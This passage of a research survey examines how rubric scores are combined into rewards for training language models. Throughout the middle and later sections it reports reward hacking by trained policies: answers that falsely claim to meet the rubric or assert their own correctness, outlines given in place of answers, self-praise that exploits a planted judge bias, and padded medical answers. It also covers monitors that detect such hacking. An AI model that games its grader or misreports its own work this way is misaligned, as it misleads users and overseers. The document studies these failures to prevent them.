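| Item | Weight | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more than red | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
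| States that sunlight contains all the colours | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Uses words a ten-year-old knows | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Includes an everyday comparison | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions red sunsets | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests an experiment | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Ends with a question for the child | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The wrong answer scores higher because four optional items together are worth more than the essential one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes gains under a weighted sum as "mutually compensatory". Giving the essential item a weight above 1.2 would reverse the order here, but each easy item added to the rubric raises the weight required.

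The number of possible totals does not by itself determine how freely a policy can trade one checklist item for another. A response can make up for failing an item by passing others unless that item's weight exceeds the combined weight of the rest. When ten items have weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, the most important item meets this condition because the other nine add up to only 511. Under this reward, which has 1,024 values, no combination of other items can make up for failing the most important one. Under the reward with 11 values, all items have equal weight, so any item can replace any other.

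### Other ways to combine the items

The table applies several alternatives to the same seven items. The two-group version puts the first two items in one group and the other five in another. A response receives a group's combined weight only if it meets every item in that group.

| Method | Possible rewards | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer | What a response can trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
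| Weighted sum | 22 | 0.67 | 0.72 | Any item for others of equal or greater total weight |
| One overall grade from 1 to 10 | 10 | Up to the judge | Up to the judge | Whatever the judge tolerates |
| All or nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Two all-or-nothing groups | 4 | 0.47 | 0.53 | One whole group for the other |
| Weighted sum with the essential item as a gate | 16 | 0.67 | 0 | Only the other items |
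| Lower weights for items the policy has mastered | Up to 128 | 0.93 | 0.48 | Any item, at changing rates |

Gunjal and colleagues compare the weighted sum of checklist items, which they call *explicit aggregation*, with *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. With implicit aggregation, a capable judge can keep credit for an experiment from offsetting a wrong explanation, but the developer can no longer see how much each item counted. Implicit aggregation gave the best results when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, and they describe fixed weights as potentially brittle.

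They also tested rubric design on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. The second result is hard to interpret because HealthBench adds up criteria, so responses that cover more of them score higher.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) lists all-or-nothing scoring as one of two standard measures for instruction following, the other being the share of constraints met. In an example from *AdvancedIF* (2025), a response recommending hikes in the Ozarks met six of seven items, but its headers were bold without also being italic and underlined. It would score 0.86 as a share and 0 under all-or-nothing scoring, the same as a response that met no items.

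Yu and colleagues gate the weighted sum, setting it to zero if any essential item scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential items earn only partial credit. *CARE* (2026) does the same for violations of items written to prevent reward hacking, and *V-Rubrics* (2026) lets a confirmed pitfall cancel the credit for the answer and the other items. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph to adjust each item's credit according to the items it depends on.

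A gate stops a single response from making up for a missed essential item with points from other items, but training optimises the average reward over many responses. A policy that passes the gate 80% of the time and scores 0.8 when it passes averages 0.64. One that passes 90% of the time and scores 0.6 when it passes averages 0.54, so training favours the policy that misses essential items twice as often.

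A gate can also magnify small differences. Yu and colleagues first rescale each item's scores within a group of responses, because a program that measures text similarity may give 0.9 or more both to an answer with one mistake and to an answer with ten. If every response is above the threshold for an item, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. If scores on two essential items range from 0.98 to 0.99, for example, a response with 0.98 on both is rescaled to 0.5 on each. That counts as partial credit on two essential items, so the response earns nothing. Their method outperformed training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 visual benchmarks, but the two methods differed in much more than the gate.

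A developer can give each item **diminishing returns** by reducing its weight as the policy gets better at it. The table multiplies each weight by the policy's failure rate on that item, assuming pass rates of 10% for the essential item, 50% for the important ones and 90% for the optional ones, so the optional items count for very little. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly shifts training towards the items a policy can still learn from, but keeps the human weights for evaluation. However, the reward is still a sum, and the essential item becomes less protected as its own pass rate rises. If the policy never passes that item, no weight can help, because every response in the group gets the same score on it.

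### Finer and coarser verdicts on each item

The verdict on each item can also be finer than pass/fail. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) defines a response as acceptable only if it gets a "yes" on every checklist question, but its training data come from an average of item scores, weighted by importance. To score an item, the method averages 25 scores from a judge, each from 0 to 100. If a program can also check the item, the method converts the program's verdict to 0 or 100 and averages it with the judge's score.

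The method uses these totals only to pick the better of two responses for DPO, so the final signal is binary. To avoid near-ties, it keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. Near-ties can remain, because a response that is far ahead on one item can be far behind on another. In those pairs, a tiny difference between the totals determines which response the policy learns to prefer.

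The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes coarsening in the other direction. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, trained a 32-billion-parameter agent to write research reports and at first scored each item as fully satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). Strong judge models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about the middle category. StepFun therefore made the verdicts binary, with a different rule for merits and faults:

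| Verdict | Item describing a merit | Item describing a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| Partially satisfied | 0 | 1 |
| Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |

A partly met merit gets no points, and a partial fault loses as many points as a full one. This removes the least reliable distinction from each item, but StepFun still adds up the verdicts by weight. With 20 equally weighted merits, the number of possible totals falls only from 41 to 21, and a report can still make up for one missing merit with another.

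### Changing only how the items combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether compensation causes reward hacking by keeping the rubric items fixed and changing how they are combined. A weighted sum adds a fixed amount to the reward for each satisfied item, however hard the item is to satisfy. Correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care may add as much as a reminder to drink water, even though the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy often gets wrong and the reminder takes almost no effort. Maximizing the average reward therefore doesn't favor the decision over the reminder. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective and doesn't claim to prove what the training algorithm will do.

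It proposes *ProRubric*, a method that sorts the items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical consultation. A language model rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge passes a group only if the response meets all its items and the failure clause does not apply.

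For example, one rubric about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident has 32 items with a total weight of 233. Listing the urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, so omitting them costs about 4% of the reward. ProRubric sorts the items into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20, which allows only 16 possible rewards. If the items in a group pass independently, the benefit of improving item $i$ in group $k$ is

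$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l}\prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the weight of the group. In a group of six items, if the other five each pass 80% of the time, improving the sixth pays 33% of the group's weight per unit of pass rate. If they pass 50% of the time, it pays only 3%. An easy item is thus worth little until the policy also does well on the harder items in its group.

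**Edits before training.** The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward, in hundredths of a point:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same items in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
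| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its key advice, name one extra item and still gain about 6 points, if the two effects add up. Grouping removed the reward for naming an item but did not much increase the number of points lost by deleting the key advice, possibly because many groups had already failed for other reasons.

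**Results after training.** The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO for 300 steps, using eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They measured *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's criteria for each specific prompt, and *appropriateness*, the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that training did not use. The second set asks, for instance, whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. The trained results are averages over three runs:

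| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with four levels of credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
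| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose, appropriateness fell by more than half, and answers grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote a 10,890-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which warns against an overly verbose referral. The ProRubric policy met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

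Grouping the same items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of the loss, so length alone was not the cause. Tripling the weight of critical items and removing the weight from formatting and duplicate items did not help either.

An overall grade from 1 to 10 and four levels of credit per group both worked as well as ProRubric, so the coarseness of the reward does not explain the improvement. The researchers therefore do not claim that all-or-nothing scoring is better. None of the successful rewards scores each item separately and adds up the results.

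The wording of the rubric also matters. The researchers tried adding one item to the weighted sum, to check whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with no loss of coverage, almost as large an improvement as grouping gave. The new item had between a fifth and a half of the combined weight of the others, and it closely resembled the physicians' criteria, so they left it out of their method.

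A KL penalty had an even larger effect on appropriateness. With a coefficient of 0.04, the weighted sum reached 49.3, but its coverage fell to 28.4, not far above the untrained model's. The researchers conclude that the penalty helps only by stopping the policy from learning. At a coefficient of 0.01, the method of combining items mattered most. ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum.

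None of these policies matched the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up its groups, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over the weighted-sum policy in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna, a model from another family, in 94%. They chose the untrained model over ProRubric in 33% and 80% of decided pairs, respectively, so they disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved the model.

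Imitation learning did better on these two measures. A model trained to copy existing responses, each the best of six by rubric score, scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on coverage. This suggests that choosing among a few responses by rubric score is safer than optimizing that score for hundreds of steps, although the original responses may have been better to begin with. However, the imitation model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, while ProRubric's score barely changed.

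The researchers repeated the comparison in science, dialogue and writing, using four general criteria for appropriateness. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The science rubrics asked for things like derivations, so just naming an item earned nothing. Regrouping the original items or giving one overall grade recovered at most 3.2 points in science, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The researchers do not know why appropriateness rose in writing, but they suggest that a policy may work extra material into a story or essay instead of adding it at the end.

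## What happens when policies train on checklist scores

A checklist score can reward the wrong behavior in three ways. The judge can give a *wrong verdict*, passing an item that the response does not meet. The checklist can have a *missing item*, so something important, such as keeping the answer short enough to read, doesn't affect the score. Or a response can *trade items off*, making up for failing an important item by meeting several easy ones.

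Four studies from 2026 trained policies on rubric scores and tracked what went wrong. None was designed to compare finer rewards with coarser ones, so they show which failures occur and how large they are, but not directly whether a coarser reward would have prevented them.

### Wrong verdicts from a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In all four runs, the reward was the weighted share of checklist items met, so the runs varied the judge's accuracy but not how fine-grained the reward was.

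A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses on the same items. On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini's grades matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical items and 75.8% of science items. GPT-OSS-120B's grades matched it on 92.1% of items in both fields.

To track exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at items that had just begun to earn credit. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge passes item $k$ now but failed it 25 steps earlier, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Summing over all prompts and items, with weights $w_k$,

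$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters gave almost the same medical result with the weak judge, so a larger policy did not avoid the problem.

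A rising rate does not by itself prove that training favours judge errors, because once a policy has learned the items it can meet, few real gains remain and false credits make up a larger share of new credits, even if the judge is no more lenient than before. The HealthBench results are better evidence. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, although the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316 and stayed near its peak.

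The strong judge's exploitation rate is also hard to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts and found that the panel members were only about as accurate as GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be ordinary disagreement between judges.

In 36% of 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the checklist item had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. *MetaRubric* tests for such errors by removing the evidence an item requires and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

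A panel of frontier models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so anyone relying on it would have had no reason to stop earlier.

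### Responses that claim to meet the criteria

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a policy for rubric training. In the first, the policy imitated complete answers from a larger model that saw the rubric and was told to maximize the score. In the second, *on-policy distillation*, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both policies then trained on a reward that summed the weights of the rubric items Qwen3-32B marked as passed. The experiment varied the starting policy and kept the fineness of the reward the same.

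After 600 training steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the imitation policy's responses and 1.7% of the distilled policy's for mentioning the rubric or asserting their own correctness, structure or length. One prompt asked for a derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The imitation policy wrote that its answer included the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. That answer scored 1.000, while the distilled policy's answer, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

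The same judge then regraded the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims and to quote the text that met each content item. The imitation policy's average over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled policy's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The new grading instructions caused almost all of the drop, and an automatic check of the quotations removed only another 0.018. The judge could therefore recognize most of these false claims, but its first prompt had no instruction to look for them.

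The regrading covered only responses that the keyword search had flagged, so it would miss other kinds of false credit in the distilled policy's answers. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every response to held-out science questions by a similar rule, and the difference was much smaller. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, imitation scored 0.815 and distillation scored 0.829. But GPT-4o-mini is also the weak judge that policies exploited in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

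Removing the instruction to maximize the score led to a different exploit, in which the imitation policy learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it listed examples to provide and implications to discuss, and received full marks. Regrading lowered this policy's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Wrong verdicts can also make a fine-grained reward useless for learning. At step 600 of the first imitation run, all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of groups. Those groups provided no learning signal, even though the rubric allowed many different totals.

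### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases so that they could see when exploitation began. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second gave a yes/no verdict on whether the response had an irrelevant feature. The policy trained on

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

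where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present. The four features were particular words, blessings or polite closing phrases, praise of the response itself, and a fixed structure.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on medical questions, with one bias per run. They defined the start of hacking as the step by which the biased reward had clearly diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The table gives that step for each run, with an odds ratio in brackets. The ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps, so a value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor ones.

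| Planted bias | Instruction following | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Tone | No hacking | 68 (1.02) |
| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |
| Fixed structure | 301 (0.86) | No hacking |

Hacking started later when the feature tended to appear in poor responses, plausibly because the lower clean score of such a response cancels part of its bonus. Six runs are too few to rule out other causes, especially how often the policy produced each feature before training. The researchers suggest that hacking did not appear in two runs because the features were rare there.

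The self-praise bonus did the most damage. Clean training raised the medical policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1.

To test whether a smaller bonus helps, three runs per feature used bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. In the medical runs, particular words reached 20% prevalence after 139, 93 and 80 steps, respectively. In the instruction-following runs, the fixed structure reached 20% after 171, 171 and 169 steps. Cutting the bonus by 70% delayed the first exploit but made almost no difference to the second. The runs varied the size of a yes/no bonus, not the fineness of the reward, but they are further evidence that shrinking a spurious preference may not stop a policy from learning it.

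Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent to find when hacking began from training logs. It had the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate clean and biased scores. It compared early and late responses, looked for a feature that had spread, measured how often it appeared and narrowed down the step at which it began to increase sharply. The agent's best version was off by 20 steps on average over the six runs with hacking. General coding agents also detected hacking in all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor that examined 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when it could see the scores. The test left out the two runs without hacking, so it did not measure the false alarm rate.

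### Hiding part of the checklist

The remedy in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is to hide a random part of each rubric at every training step, leaving at least three items visible. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same visible items, so their scores are comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, both graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. The *proxy–gold gap* is the training judge's average score minus the stronger judge's. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of items that the training judge passes and the stronger judge fails. If items are weighted equally, the gap equals the overclaim fraction minus the share of items that only the stronger judge passes. Such items were rare, so the two measures are usually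 close.

When Qwen3-8B trained on complete medical rubrics, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A fixed bias in either judge could explain a constant gap, but not one score falling while the other rises. The table compares this run with others that hid part of the rubric. "Late" values are averages over steps 400 to 600, and all values are percentages:

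| Share of items hidden | Medical: peak gold score | Medical: late gold score | Medical: late overclaim | Science: peak gold score | Science: late gold score | Science: late overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Hiding checklist items reduced the later decline and barely changed the peak, much as the sigmoid did in Fu and colleagues' experiments. On science questions, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a policy that scored about 10 points higher than the late average with half the items hidden, but finding that peak requires regular checks by the expensive judge.

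The theory in the paper suggests why the decline slows without stopping. Let $\delta_k$ be a response's verdict on item $k$ minus the group's average verdict, so that $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$ is its lead over the group on the full rubric. If training hides each item with probability $f$, its lead $\tilde{u}$ on the visible items has

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{u}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde{u}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

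Hiding checklist items adds noise but does not change which responses score higher on average, so a recurring judge error can still accumulate over many prompts.

Group normalization also makes hiding items reduce the influence of some prompts more than others. If the responses to a prompt differ on only one item, hiding that item makes all their rewards equal, so hiding half the items halves the average advantage. If they differ on ten independent items of equal weight, the average advantage falls only to about 71% of its original value. Prompts whose responses differ on only one item may be common late in training, when the average reward on the training prompts is above 90%.

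Hiding too much of the rubric hurt performance. With about 60% of medical items hidden, the late gold score was 27.7%, slightly below the ordinary run's. Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, using a simplified version of Tyagi and colleagues' method, which shifts weight towards the items on which responses differ. Its late gold score was lower still, at 27.0%.

Near-duplicate items weaken the method because when one is hidden, a visible copy can keep rewarding the same behaviour. If training hides each of two duplicates independently half the time, both are hidden only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups items with similar wording and hides them together, so both are hidden half the time. Late in training, its gold scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than those from hiding items independently, across three model sizes and two fields.

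The only repeated experiment casts doubt on the smaller gains. With a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, two runs that independently hid half the items had late gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric. The 2.8-point advantage of block dropout comes from the later pair of runs, while in the earlier pair block dropout was 1.1 points worse. The 6- and 7-point gains on science questions with the larger model are harder to attribute to chance, although they come from single runs.

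Hiding half of 30 equally weighted items cuts the number of possible totals from 31 to 16. But Yang and colleagues did not train on a fixed rubric of 15 items, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having fewer totals from the effect of changing which items are visible.

### Missing items

A judge can apply every item correctly and still reward worse answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

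| | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 4.91 |
| Trained policy | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 3.89 |

Rubric items that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items about avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion items tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The policy may have made more mistakes simply because it made more claims.

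The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers defined overall quality. They instructed the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes the behaviour that the rubrics encouraged.

The evidence that missing items caused the decline is correlational, since nobody retrained the policy with more avoidance items. The policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, where avoidance items carry 22.5% of the weight, so the smaller fall in overall rating on HealthBench prompts (0.24 points) does not show that such items help. In science, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall rating from 1.65 points to 0.31. Even with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the starting model, as judged by GPT-5.4 alone.

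### Trading items off

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this explanation. It cites the same reversal and argues that adding up the items can cause it even when the items stay the same. Its main evidence is the experiment in which putting unchanged medical items into all-or-nothing groups recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Grouping rewritten items helped more with an 8-billion-parameter policy, which scored 45.8 for appropriateness with grouping and 29.5 with the weighted sum.

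The two explanations are compatible. Adding a single item about scope and relevance to the weighted sum recovered almost as much as grouping did, so missing items mattered in that experiment too. Wrong verdicts also became more common. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterward, a judge from the same model family as the training judge passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. All three failures can therefore occur in one run, and we cannot tell from an overall drop in quality how much each contributed.

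### What finer or coarser scoring could change

Coarsening a checklist's total score can either decrease or increase the reward a policy gains from the judge's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items and the policy can trick the judge into passing one of them. Under a weighted sum, the trick always adds 0.1 to the reward. Under an all-or-nothing reward, it adds 1 if the other nine items pass and nothing otherwise. If each of the nine passes independently half the time, the trick adds only 0.002 on average. If each passes 95% of the time, it adds 0.63. All-or-nothing scoring therefore rewards the trick less than a weighted sum does early in training, when items often fail, and more later, when most pass.

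All-or-nothing scoring does not protect against a trick that earns credit on every item. The answer that falsely claimed a derivation scored 1.000 and would still earn 1 under this rule, but the honest answer's reward would drop from 0.648 to 0. A pass mark of 0.6 would give both answers the same reward.

Developers could prevent some errors by splitting checklist items that have several parts, so that the judge scores each part separately and credits only those present. This would address the 36% of wrong credits that came from partly met items, provided the judge is accurate on each part.

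If no checklist item mentions a fault, changing how the items are scored cannot penalize it. A cap could at least avoid rewarding extra material once a response meets, say, 80% of the rubric, but it would have had little effect in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, where the trained policy met less than half of the items by the panel's count. Adding a penalty for the fault is more direct. Yu and colleagues, for instance, set the entire reward to zero if a response gets stuck in repetition or mixes languages.

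Whether a policy can trade one checklist item off against another depends on how the reward combines the verdicts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, giving finer credit for each group made almost no difference. *AdvancedIF* tests the effect of finer rewards more directly by training on the same rubrics with an all-or-nothing reward, the share of items met, or an equal mix of the two. The all-or-nothing reward gave the best results on a test of instruction following, but that test did not measure reward hacking.

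## What coarse rewards lose and how the signal can be restored

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information about a response. If verdict $k$ has probability $p_k$, the information in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A verdict conveys the most information on average when all possible verdicts are equally likely. That maximum is 1 bit for pass/fail and $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits, for a rating from 0 to 10. A judge that rates nearly every response an 8 conveys far less.

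The extra bits may describe something other than quality. If a response is either right or wrong, with equal probability, its correctness is one bit of information. At least 2.5 of the 3.5 bits in evenly spread ratings must then describe something else, such as length, tone or chance, so an accurate pass/fail verdict would lose nothing useful. A pass/fail verdict on an essay would lose a great deal, because essay quality varies by many degrees.

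### Groups in which every response ties

Under group normalization, a group whose responses all pass or all fail gives no learning signal. With $G$ independent responses and a pass rate of $p$, the probability of such a uniform group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

| Pass rate | 50% | 90% or 10% | 99% or 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per verdict (bits) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Variance of the reward | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
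| Uniform groups of 8 | 0.8% | 43% | 92% |
| Uniform groups of 64 | 0% | 0.1% | 53% |

A policy can have a moderate average pass rate even when most groups of responses have uniform rewards. If it passes 99% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, it averages 50%, yet in 92% of groups of eight, the responses all pass or all fail. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) therefore measures the share of prompts whose responses have any reward variance.

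Uniform groups hinder training more on hard prompts than on easy ones. At a pass rate of 99%, a lost update matters little unless the passing responses differ in quality, because the policy can gain only one more percentage point. At 1%, the policy still has almost everything to learn, and a graded reward can provide a signal because one failure may be closer to success than another. How often ratings from 0 to 10 tie depends on how widely the judge spreads them, which some experiments in the next section measured.

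### A practitioner's case for continuous rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes what uniform groups look like in training logs. One early run used a task the model could not do, and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Another run trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, with a pass/fail reward and eight attempts per problem. About 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma nearly stopped the run. But the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48, and the model was learning steadily from them.

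Verma compares a pass/fail reward to a cliff and a continuous one to a ramp. As a policy improves, it passes more of the easy prompts on every attempt but still fails the hardest ones on every attempt, so fewer prompts produce groups with both passes and failures. The reward curve then flattens, just as it would if the model had learned all it could. To distinguish this loss of signal from a true plateau, Verma recommends logging the shares of all-pass and all-fail groups separately. If most groups are one or the other, the remedy is partial credit, such as the overlap between a predicted and a true region of an image.

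Verma also gives the best counterexample, a search agent whose reward was based on F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma concludes that a continuous reward avoids the loss of signal but risks reward hacking, and considers a pass/fail reward adequate when the task itself is pass/fail and the model sometimes succeeds. On school maths, a pass/fail reward often works until performance levels off.

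For agents that need several rewards, Verma makes the extra ones depend on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{extra rewards})$$

A response with an F1 of zero earns no extra reward. The gate depends mostly on the leading factor $F_1$, since $\sigma(F_1)$ only varies between 0.50 and 0.73. A partly correct answer can still earn part of the extra reward, so this gate is softer than the all-or-nothing gates that some rubric methods use.

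### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a theoretical reason to want spread-out scores. *Reward variance* is the variance of the scores that a judge gives to one policy's responses to a prompt, and it equals half the average squared gap between two such responses. They prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the true reward by a given amount satisfies

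$$t \;\ge\; C\,\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[\,r(x,y)\,]\big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $C$ does not depend on the variance. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. When the scores of likely responses lie close together, the gradient is small. The proof shows that its rate of change is small too, so training cannot quickly escape the flat region.

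A judge can rank every pair of responses correctly and still make learning arbitrarily slow, if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. A much less accurate judge can produce faster learning if it gives one good response a clearly higher score. Which judge works best also depends on the policy, because a judge may give clearly different scores to the responses one policy tends to write but not to those of another.

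To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on five other reward models, on ArmoRM itself, and on a version of ArmoRM with the same rankings but compressed scores. All the rewards were on a common scale, and the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation. The compressed version had perfect accuracy but the lowest variance (0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five reward models), and it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first two epochs, one of the five raised the true reward more than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.256. Across the seven rewards, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one epoch, and a combination of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. With longer training on the five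 imperfect models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

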